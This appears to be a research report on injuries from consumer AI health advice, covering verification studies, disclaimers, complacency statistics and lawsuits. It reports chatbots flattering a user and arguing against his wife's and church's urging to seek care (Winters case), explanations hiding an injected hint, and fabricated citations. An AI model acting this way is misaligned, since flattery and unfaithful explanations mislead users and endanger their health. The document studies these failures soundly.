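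Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because doubts had led them to check. The questions could be about anything, and people might be more careful with medical ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), many participants did check AI answers to medical questions, often because AI had given them wrong answers before. The interface's prominent links and search tool may also have encouraged them. Even so, 21 people who saw information about the AI's uncertainty did not check.

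*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that medical training doesn't fully protect people from persuasive citations. In the study, 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After answering each question alone, they saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own answer.

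The system helped overall. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones. But their response to the AI's advice depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it:

| Situation | Desired response | No citation seemed supportive | At least one citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | Switch to the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
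| Physician right, AI wrong | Keep their own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians have good reason to use citations this way. The AI was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians thought at least one citation supported its answer, compared with 66% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and when the AI was wrong, such a passage could look like proof.

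The drop from 92% to 35% rests on only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't control which citations looked supportive, so the citations may not have caused the whole drop. A physician already unsure of their answer might have been more willing to see support in a passage and also more willing to change their mind. An experiment that randomly paired wrong answers with different citations could separate these explanations.

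A lay reader would probably do worse than the physicians did, because the physicians had already chosen an answer and knew enough to defend it. Consumers often ask because they don't have an answer. Consumer chatbots can also cite papers that don't exist, as ChatGPT-5.2 did when asked about rosacea.

### Using an AI explanation to check an answer

A reader who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it to explain the answer, or ask another chatbot whether the answer is right. Either is quicker than reading the sources. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI explanations help people check answers, using articles about threatened animals rather than health.

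In one study, 162 US adults received AI answers to questions about three articles, such as where the research took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

| Checking aid | Average time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
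|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% |

The estimates in the last column are calculated from the previous two columns, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They agree with Irons and colleagues' finding that people with the AI explanation detected significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups.

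Overall accuracy hardly shows the problem, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. People with the explanation accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for most of the wrong answers they accepted. The two may not balance out for health questions, because rejecting good advice about a rash might mean a few days of itching, while accepting a wrong dose could put someone in hospital. People in all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

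The experiment may exaggerate the danger of a second opinion from AI. Participants read that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. A second chatbot with neutral instructions might catch more errors. But someone who asks a chatbot why its own answer is right invites the same kind of justification.

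An explanation may also leave out the real reason for an answer. Another test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* added a hint pointing to the wrong option in 100 medical exam questions. The three models chose the wrong option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it in about half of these cases. A patient who writes "I'm sure it's just heartburn" could sway the answer in a similar way, and the explanation might then give sensible-sounding medical reasons for heartburn without mentioning the patient's remark. The hints were much more direct than most patients' remarks, though.

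Explanations can also make people more confident in their mistakes. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), people's average confidence in their wrong answers rose from 3.46 without AI-written explanations to 3.90 with the fullest version, although their confidence also tracked their accuracy slightly better. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that people who misjudged a claim had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People in that experiment were less confident with explanations than with retrieved passages, whether their judgements were right or wrong.

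Showing people the source text seems to be the better way to help them catch false statements. It helps much less with omissions, because the source may leave out the same information as the answer. For example, a passage about potassium and blood pressure may not mention kidney disease either.

### Medical disclaimers

If readers can't recognise a wrong answer, a company could at least warn them that the answer might be wrong. But models' answers now include such warnings much less often than they used to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, three times each. Statements that the model is not a medical professional and can't replace one appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97%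 from 2025 models.

Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies. They were rarest in answers about drug safety and interactions, at 2.5%, where a reader with tablets at home can act on an error immediately.

The decline depends partly on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to consult a doctor, which can be more useful than a statement that the model is an AI. Denecke and Gabarron cite other research in which 70% to 100% of chatbot responses included a disclaimer. The 2022 figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues used the models through developer interfaces, so they would not have seen any notice that a consumer app displays outside the answer, such as "AI can make mistakes".

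The loss of disclaimers matters only if disclaimers change what people do, and there is little evidence that they do. In Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, seven of the 15 answers had a disclaimer. Between 50% and 89% of participants would seek a second opinion after reading these answers, and the figure was almost as high as 89% for some answers without a disclaimer. The 89% was for the wrong answer about heartburn, which most participants had already recognised as wrong. The experiment can't isolate the effect of disclaimers because their wording varied and they appeared with different medical problems.

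A more basic problem is that a general disclaimer that appears on every answer can only make readers more suspicious of all the answers, without helping them tell which ones are wrong.

### More specific risk messages

Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment with 500 US adults to test whether more detailed warnings work better. A comparison group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below the chatbot's answers. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each of which described a particular risk, gave an example of a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the response. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2.

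The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about general AI risks. Explaining how language models work, for example that they generate text by probability, had no clear additional effect.

People who saw the cards were not significantly more or less confident about when to use AI than the comparison group (an average of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97). In the comparison group, people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most certain about when to rely on them. Among those who saw the cards, people who knew least were closer in both respects to those who knew more.

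The written comments suggest why lower trust may not lead to better decisions. Many participants concluded that they should check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. One said that some of the example responses had seemed "fine before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". The researchers could point out the mistakes on the cards because they knew where they were, but a person reading a new answer doesn't have that help.

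Zhou and colleagues measured trust, not whether people caught more errors. If the cards made people equally suspicious of good and bad answers, wrong advice would do less harm, but people would also be less likely to follow good advice. Participants were also paid and had to wait five seconds on each card before they could respond, whereas ordinary users would probably skip most of the cards.

A warning about the particular advice could be more useful than one about AI in general. With a warning about kidney disease in the potassium advice, for example, readers can check whether they have the condition. Zhou and colleagues recommend warnings that fit the situation, as do Denecke and Gabarron, but neither team tested whether these help people catch wrong answers. A model that leaves out something important because it failed to identify the risk will probably leave out the warning too.

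## How trust in a mostly accurate system weakens checking

The experiments on spotting errors each showed people a single batch of answers. But someone who uses a chatbot at home may ask it questions for years, and almost every answer may seem fine. According to premise 6 of the argument, people with this experience check less than they should, so the share of harmful errors they miss (*m*) rises as the error rate (*e*) falls.

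People are likely to check a mostly accurate system less carefully for three reasons. Each person encounters very few errors, attention slips when there is little to find, and checking takes effort but rarely finds an error.

### Trust, reliance and complacency

Trust is a user's belief that the system's answers are right, while reliance is acting on an answer, whether or not the user believes it. A man may doubt a chatbot's advice about his rash but follow it because the clinic is closed until Monday. He may also trust the advice completely but never buy the cream it recommends.

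Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the question at hand. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, take the idea from Lee and See's research on automation. Overtrust leads people to accept errors, while undertrust leads them to pass up good help. Suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time about colds and 85% of the time about drug interactions. Someone who expects it to be right 98% of the time on everything trusts it about the right amount on colds and far too much on drug interactions.

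Complacency, or checking less than the error rate and the stakes warrant, is different from rarely checking, since many answers aren't worth checking.

Researchers have often measured trust with general questionnaires about technology or with a single question they wrote themselves. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about a specific piece of AI health advice. People rate five statements about trust, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and five about distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks."

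The researchers tested the scale with 385 UK adults, who each read about a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. They then read advice from an OpenAI model and chose again. For 146 of them, the advice differed from their first choice, so the researchers could see who switched to follow it. People with higher trust scores switched more often, but the correlation was only 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trust scores therefore accounted for about an eighth of the variation in who followed the advice. Scores on a widely used questionnaire about trust in automation had a weaker correlation, 0.24.

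The TAIGHA scale measures how much people trust one answer just after reading it. It doesn't measure whether the advice was right and deserved that trust, or how trust changes over a year of use.

### What a run of good answers can prove

Suppose someone has asked a chatbot 300 health questions and never had a bad answer. If the error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* good answers in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *e* gives a simple upper limit, known as the rule of three:

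**Highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n**

After 300 correct answers, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses one of their examples, in which none of 167 patients had a reaction but the risk could still have been as high as 1.8%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read reports of operations with no complications.

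The rule gives the highest error rate that a clean record allows. The next table instead starts from the true error rate and shows the share of users who would see no errors in 300 answers, if errors are random.

| True error rate | Users who meet no error in 300 answers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 300 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |

Someone who asks an AI system five health questions a month would take five years to ask 300. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, about three quarters of people who ask that many questions would have received no wrong answers. They could not tell from this record whether the true error rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

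Users are in a worse position than this, because they know only about the errors they notice. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, people rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy answers. If a user notices 13% of errors, the error rate could still be nearly 8% even if 300 answers all seemed fine. Users discover some mistakes later, when a rash gets worse or a pharmacist objects. But many symptoms clear up whatever the person does, so users may credit a bad answer for their recovery.

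Good answers to easy questions are also weak evidence that a system will answer hard ones well. A user who has received two hundred good answers about colds and sore muscles still knows little about how reliable the system is on drug interactions.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining a person's own clean record with everything else known about the risk. A user who had read that about 5% of a chatbot's answers were unsafe should not feel reassured by 30 safe ones, since about one user in five would get 30 safe answers at that error rate.

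Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how people respond to rare events they learn about from experience. They gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of options for small amounts of real money. Half read the odds, while the other half could press two buttons as often as they liked to see what each one paid before choosing.

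In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from pressing the buttons.

Students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem. Across all six problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its odds predicted. Someone who has never seen the big loss can't weigh it against the small certain one, so much of the effect may come from small samples rather than bad reasoning about what people saw.

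A chatbot user who skips checking takes a similar gamble, saving a little effort for certain but risking a rare, large loss. The analogy is inexact because the "rare" outcomes in the experiment had a 2.5% to 20% chance of happening, far higher than the chance of a serious error should be in a good chatbot, and they cost the students only pennies. But when errors are rarer, fewer people encounter them.

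The students who read the odds behaved as if rare events were more likely than they were. So a published error rate for, say, questions about stopping medicines might affect people more than years of good answers do, and could even make them too cautious.

### Attention slips when there is little to find

Psychologists were studying how people monitor automated systems long before chatbots existed. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had people watch for one failure during a 30-minute session. Among people doing either a simple task or several complex ones at once, more noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. People doing a single complex task did equally well in both periods.

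In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are prone to complacency as well as beginners, that simple practice doesn't overcome it, and that it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot about one child's fever while making dinner for another.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, in a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare, which makes sense for someone who has learned that there is usually nothing to find.

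These experiments support the general idea, but they differ from health questions in two important ways. Half an hour at a screen is tiring in a way that asking a few questions a week is not. Also, anyone can recognise a hammer when they look straight at it, but a reader may study a wrong dose carefully and still accept it. Paying closer attention would therefore help mainly with errors the reader can recognise.

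### When checking stops being worth the effort

A person who pays full attention may still decide not to check. Checking is worthwhile only if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the effort:

**Check if e × d × L > c**

Here *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking catches the error, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the effort of checking. Both *L* and *c* are measured in minutes so that they can be compared. The numbers below are invented. They assume that a harmful mistake about a seizure drug takes away 30 days of healthy life on average, because stopping such a drug suddenly can cause dangerous seizures.

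| | Whether to take a multivitamin in the morning or the evening | Whether to stop a seizure drug |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong answer (L) | 10 minutes of mild nausea | 43,200 minutes (30 days) |
| How the person checks | Reads another website | Calls a pharmacist |
| Chance of catching the error (d) | 50% | 90% |
| Effort (c) | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Expected saving if 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong | 0.3 seconds | 39 minutes |
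| Error rate at which checking breaks even | 100% | About 1 in 2,600 |

An answer about a multivitamin isn't worth checking, but it is worth calling to check an answer about a seizure drug even if 99.9% of such answers are right.

But people have to guess *e*, largely from experience. Someone who has never noticed a bad answer may put it at roughly zero, which makes the expected saving roughly zero too, however large the loss. The effort of checking, though, is obvious every time. In a US survey by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, one person explained why they didn't check: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

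Employers face the same problem when they want staff to check an AI system's work. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable. Some employers might do better with a less reliable system, because it keeps their staff engaged. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) extends the result by showing that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of sustaining any checking at all grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

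The rarer the errors, the larger the bonus an employer must offer to make checking worthwhile for an employee. Suppose an employee values the effort of a careful review at £1, the review catches every error, and the employer pays a bonus whenever the finished work is correct. If 10% of the AI's outputs contain an error, the review changes the result one time in ten, so the bonus must be at least £10. If 1 output in 1,000 contains an error, the bonus must be at least £1,000, and the employer has to pay it for nearly every piece of work.

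Consumers have no employer to raise their bonus for checking. Their only reward is the harm they avoid, and that harm doesn't grow as errors become rarer. At some level of accuracy, a person who weighs that reward against the effort will stop checking.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes a model in which a small improvement in the AI can lead a person who still delegates a task to stop checking the result entirely. In the seizure example, this happens when errors become rarer than about 1 in 2,600. Across a population, checking would decline more gradually because people differ in how they value their time and their health.

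### Can a more accurate system do more harm?

The strong version of premise 6 is that a system can become more accurate and still injure more people. Three hypothetical systems show when this could happen.

| Answers with a harmful error (e) | Errors that readers catch | Errors that readers miss (m) | Harmful errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 2% of answers |
| 4% | 20% | 80% | 3.2% of answers |
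| 1% | None | 100% | 1% of answers |

When the system's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, more errors get past readers, because their checking declines by more than the system improves. At 1%, fewer errors get past them than at 10%, even though they have stopped checking altogether.

If the old system has error rate e₁ and readers miss a share m₁ of the errors, and the new one has e₂ and m₂, more errors get through when e₂ × m₂ is greater than e₁ × m₁. Rearranged, the condition for a reversal is:

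**m₂ / m₁ > e₁ / e₂**

Going from 10% to 4% cuts errors by a factor of 2.5, while the missed share rises by a factor of 4, so the condition holds. Because readers can't miss more than 100% of errors, a reversal also requires e₂ to be greater than e₁ × m₁. With the first system, harmful errors get through in 2% of answers, so a system with an error rate below 2% can't do worse per answer, even if its users miss every error.

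This limit makes a reversal unlikely when readers are already poor at spotting errors, because complacency can't reduce effective checking much further. In Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, participants missed 42% of the inaccurate answers, counting neutral ratings as misses. At that rate, a new system could do more harm per answer only if it cut errors by less than 58%. At the 87% miss rate in Shekar and colleagues' experiment, it would have to cut them by less than 13%.

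The luggage experiment shows the same thing. When tools appeared in 1 in 100 images instead of half of them, the volunteers missed about four times the share of tools, but there were only one-fiftieth as many tools. In every 1,000 images, they would have missed about 35 tools when tools were common and 3 when they were rare.

A reversal is more plausible when people give up a check that works well, such as asking a pharmacist. When a tiny improvement in the AI leads the person in the seizure example to stop calling, their expected harm rises tenfold, from 1.7 to 16.7 minutes per question. It won't return to its previous level until errors are rarer than about 1 in 26,000.

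By their own estimate, though, this person is no worse off, because the extra risk they accepted matters as much to them as the 15 minutes they saved by not calling. If people judge the error rate correctly, a more accurate system can cause more injuries, but it can't leave them worse off overall when the effort they save is included.

Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a model of workers who divide limited time between projects. When workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their combined output. When they overestimate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the combined output worse. When they underestimate it, output still improves, but more slowly. The model has not been fitted to health questions, but it suggests that misjudging the AI's accuracy is a bigger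 worry than reduced checking itself.

People can keep misjudging an AI tool even after using it. Qi and Wang cite an experiment by the research group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had saved them time. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones.

All of this concerns harm per answer. Trust can also change how many questions people ask (*N*), how often they act on the answers (*a*), and how serious the questions are, which affects the average damage (*s*). Total harm rises if:

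**(N₂/N₁) × (m₂/m₁) × (a₂/a₁) × (s₂/s₁) > e₁/e₂**

Suppose people move from the system with 10% errors to the one with 1%. Half as many errors get through per answer. If people also ask three times as many questions, the total number that get through rises by half. Total harm would also rise by half if people asked the same number of questions but switched from asking about colds to asking about their heart medicines, and the average mistake did three times as much damage.

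Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes this point about institutions such as patent offices, where undetected errors can increase if the volume of AI-written documents grows faster than the error rate falls. It may apply even more strongly to consumers, because the number of questions they can ask has no upper limit, unlike *m*. Regular use of chatbots for health has grown quickly in the US since 2024. Better answers are only one possible reason, and the extra questions also bring benefits. Still, growth in use seems more likely to increase injuries than complacency alone.

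### Is it a mistake to check less?

People who check a reliable system less often may be making good use of their time. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers can't call someone complacent just because they missed a failure. A person who checks an instrument as often as they should will still miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to work out the best rate of checking and then show that the person checked less often than that.

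This is a good objection to much of what people say about overtrust in chatbots. If most questions are like the one about multivitamins, most people should rarely check the answers, and a survey showing that they don't check isn't evidence of a problem.

The problem comes when people trust every answer equally. Suppose someone asks 99 questions like the multivitamin question and one about stopping a seizure drug, and the system gets 1 in 1,000 of each kind wrong.

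| Habit | Effort | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Check everything | 510 minutes | 39 minutes | −471 minutes |
| Check only the seizure answer | 15 minutes | 39 minutes | +24 minutes |

Checking nothing is far better than checking everything, so it is a sensible choice for a person who wants one rule for all questions. They would do better still to make one exception and check the answer about the seizure drug. Their average level of trust may be about right, but it is too high for that answer.

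In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of participants said they adjusted their trust according to what was at stake. One trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. The questions were open-ended, so others may do the same without having mentioned it.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) found that higher stakes made people more suspicious of surprising advice. In the study, 1,502 US adults saw advice about diet and about chest discomfort that was attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They found counterintuitive advice less credible than intuitive advice, and the gap was wider for chest discomfort. They also trusted the same advice more when it was attributed to the human nurse than to either AI.

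This caution is only partly useful. The counterintuitive advice in the experiment was accurate, so participants were doubting good answers because the answers surprised them. People would probably not give the same extra scrutiny to a wrong answer that fits what they already believe.

People also can't always tell when the stakes are high. For most readers, advice to eat more potassium-rich food is about as risky as advice about multivitamins, but it can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. A reader whose kidney disease is undiagnosed has no reason to check the advice more carefully.

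Knowing where a system tends to fail would help people check it. According to Wharton, checking takes less effort when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can concentrate on the weak ones. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review one experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people catch errors in three different kinds of task. General warnings had weaker and more mixed effects. But none of the experiments they reviewed compared how closely people check answers on different subjects, so it is unclear whether people naturally check a health answer more carefully than an answer about a hotel booking, for example.

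### How people check now

Surveys differ widely on how often people check AI output. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or the Ad Council's research institute, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or not at all. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked.

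When Ding and colleagues recorded what people did instead of asking them, participants checked a citation for only about 10% of the answers that had one. This is consistent with the figures above, since someone who checks one answer in ten checks "sometimes" but not regularly. None of these figures is specific to health, and people may take more care with a question about their heart than one about a film.

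The reasons people gave Kelley and colleagues are more informative than the totals. About a quarter compared answers with other sources, mostly by searching the web. But 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which won't catch errors that look reasonable. Some had stopped checking because AI had proved accurate, including one who had "become more trusting of its responses" after using it for a long time. Premise 6 predicts this change, but a sensible person would also check less if the answers really had improved, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

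The best evidence against premise 6 is *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 people, most of whom use chatbots daily. Two thirds agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and people who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say so (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). For these users, checking may be a habit that has little to do with trust.

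The result is uncertain. After Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every question, the correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That is still compatible with either no relationship or a modest one in the expected direction. Most participants were students, and three quarters studied or worked in computing or engineering. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and participants may have overstated how much they check.

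Other surveys link trust to how much people use chatbots. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed 115 university students and found that more frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less. Good experiences may have increased the frequent users' trust, or students who already trusted ChatGPT may have used it more. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier research on teenagers whose trust in a chatbot was more an unthinking sense of familiarity than a belief that it was right. Researchers could miss this kind of trust if they ask people whether they trust an answer, because the question makes people think about it.

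### What happens over months of use

Noticing errors can reduce people's trust in a system. About two thirds of the participants in Ryser and colleagues' survey had noticed a false answer from a language model. When asked how such errors affected their trust, 31% reported a large loss, 20% a small one and 49% no change. Noticing an error can therefore restore some of the checking that people stopped doing after getting good answers. Unnoticed errors don't have this effect, and as models improve, users will notice fewer errors that remind them to check.

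Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether they check less. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) did this on a very small scale, collecting 182 conversations from eight people over two weeks and asking them to reassess the answers later. Trust tended to fall. People sometimes changed their ratings after checking an answer or trying it out, for example by cooking a recipe or running code.

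That finding probably doesn't carry over to health. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework, and bad code often fails within seconds. But someone who follows bad advice about blood pressure may feel fine for years.

No published study appears to have followed consumers' checking of AI health answers over months or years. Blanchard and colleagues found that even one-off studies of how consumers doubt, check and rely on false AI answers in real settings are rare. The argument that consumers become complacent therefore rests on statistics, laboratory studies of other tasks, and self-reports. A direct test would follow the same users for at least a year, record which answers they checked and how, and have clinicians identify the wrong answers and rate how dangerous they were. If users were becoming complacent, they would check fewer of the dangerous answers over time, even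 when the chatbot had not become more accurate.

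## Recorded injuries and deaths, and why they are hard to count

Two reports in medical journals and a handful of lawsuits against OpenAI describe the best-known injuries linked to AI health answers. They show that a wrong answer can get through every step of the harm chain and hurt someone, but they can't show how often that happens.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

To blame an injury on an AI answer, someone has to show that the system gave the advice, that the person acted because of it, that the action caused the injury, and that the injury would not have happened anyway. No source provides good evidence on all four points.

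| Evidence | Strongest on | Weakest on |
|---|---|---|
| Published case report | The illness, because doctors examined the patient and ran tests | The conversation, which the doctors may know only from the patient |
| Court complaint | The conversation, if the lawyers have the chat history | Facts that help the defendant, because one side chose what to include |
| Survey of clinicians or patients | How many people report an experience | Whether the AI answer caused the injury |
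| Incident database | Finding cases that resemble each other | How common the cases are, because it holds only what someone chose to report |

A case report that includes the whole conversation would be the best evidence about a single injury. A legal complaint is weaker evidence than it looks, even when it quotes hundreds of messages, because it states what the plaintiff hopes to prove before the defendant has responded.

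### Two case reports

In 2025, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk published a report on a man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. According to DeVerna and colleagues, he was 60, had read about the harms of salt (sodium chloride), and asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. The bromide caused paranoia and hallucinations, and his doctors treated him for days before he was lucid enough to tell them about the substitution.

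The doctors could not retrieve the conversation, and wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what ChatGPT had told the man. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide, with no specific health warning. That makes his account plausible. But ChatGPT may have been listing chemical substitutes for another purpose, such as cleaning, and he may have taken the list as dietary advice.

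Bromide almost certainly made the man ill, but it is much less certain that ChatGPT told him to eat it. If ChatGPT gave him a list without asking what it was for, that was an error of omission. He didn't notice the error, and he could get bromide without a prescription.

The other report, from 2024, describes a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain. The symptoms pass, but they can warn of a stroke. ChatGPT's mistaken assessment of the symptoms falsely reassured the patient, who waited to get treatment. The doctors considered the delay potentially life-threatening. The harm was a period of avoidable risk rather than a lasting injury, and the causal link is only moderately strong, because people who haven't asked a chatbot also put off getting help for symptoms that fade.

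### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes many of his conversations with GPT-4o, the model he used in ChatGPT. The account below comes from his lawyers, and no court has tested it.

Winters had seen several doctors since 2022 and felt they largely dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024, at first to ask about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked that October why his thigh went numb, it told him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers say that ChatGPT gave this advice less often as he used it more, and that by March 2025 it was giving him a dosing schedule for supplements.

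On 4 June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home and gave ChatGPT his blood pressure readings. Four days later a worse one made him abandon a sermon. Paramedics examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. He felt faint when he moved around, so he spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner.

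ChatGPT encouraged him to stay there. It told him "your current careful recliner-based micro-recovery is exactly what's buying your future", and that his condition would count as serious only after at least 8 to 10 more episodes. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". In July he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and it answered that this was very likely minor and "not something dangerous". Within a day he was in intensive care with massive blood clots in both lungs (a pulmonary embolism).

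His doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he moved too little, but they thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms at home. If the weeks in the recliner produced the clots, ChatGPT's advice to stay there may have helped cause them. If he already had clots in early June, the main harm was delay, because doctors could have treated him weeks sooner. Winters stresses the delay, saying in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that he had "serious symptoms of a pulmonary embolism for six weeks" that ChatGPT attributed to something else. Both accounts could be true if small clots formed early and larger ones developed after weeks of sitting.

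It is also unclear what he would have done without ChatGPT. The dizziness alone would have kept him in a chair much of the time, and the paramedics had just given him a reason not to worry. But a hospital could have scanned his lungs, and people around him were already urging him to go to one.

ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, makes the link sound firmer than it is. According to the summary, his physicians attributed the embolism to immobility from following the chatbot's advice. In the complaint, the physicians attribute it to immobility, and the claim that the chatbot's advice was to blame comes from the lawyers.

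ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. He added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem. That is fair in this case, given the years of frustration with doctors and the paramedics' reassurance. But Winters only needs to show that ChatGPT was a substantial cause, not the only one.

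The most unusual failure in the chain of events leading to harm is that other people spotted the error and it made no difference. Church members wanted the man to go to hospital. After the embolism his wife, a registered nurse, wanted him to attend the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended, but ChatGPT wrote that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation". Estimates of how many errors readers miss are usually based on the assumption that readers will listen when someone else warns them, but a chatbot can undo that protection by arguing against the warning.

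### The death of Bowen Wan

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) summarises their complaint, which concerns lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures. Wan had had epilepsy since her youth and took 400 mg a day. Amazon was eliminating her job, she thought the drug was affecting her speech, and she wanted to be more fluent in interviews.

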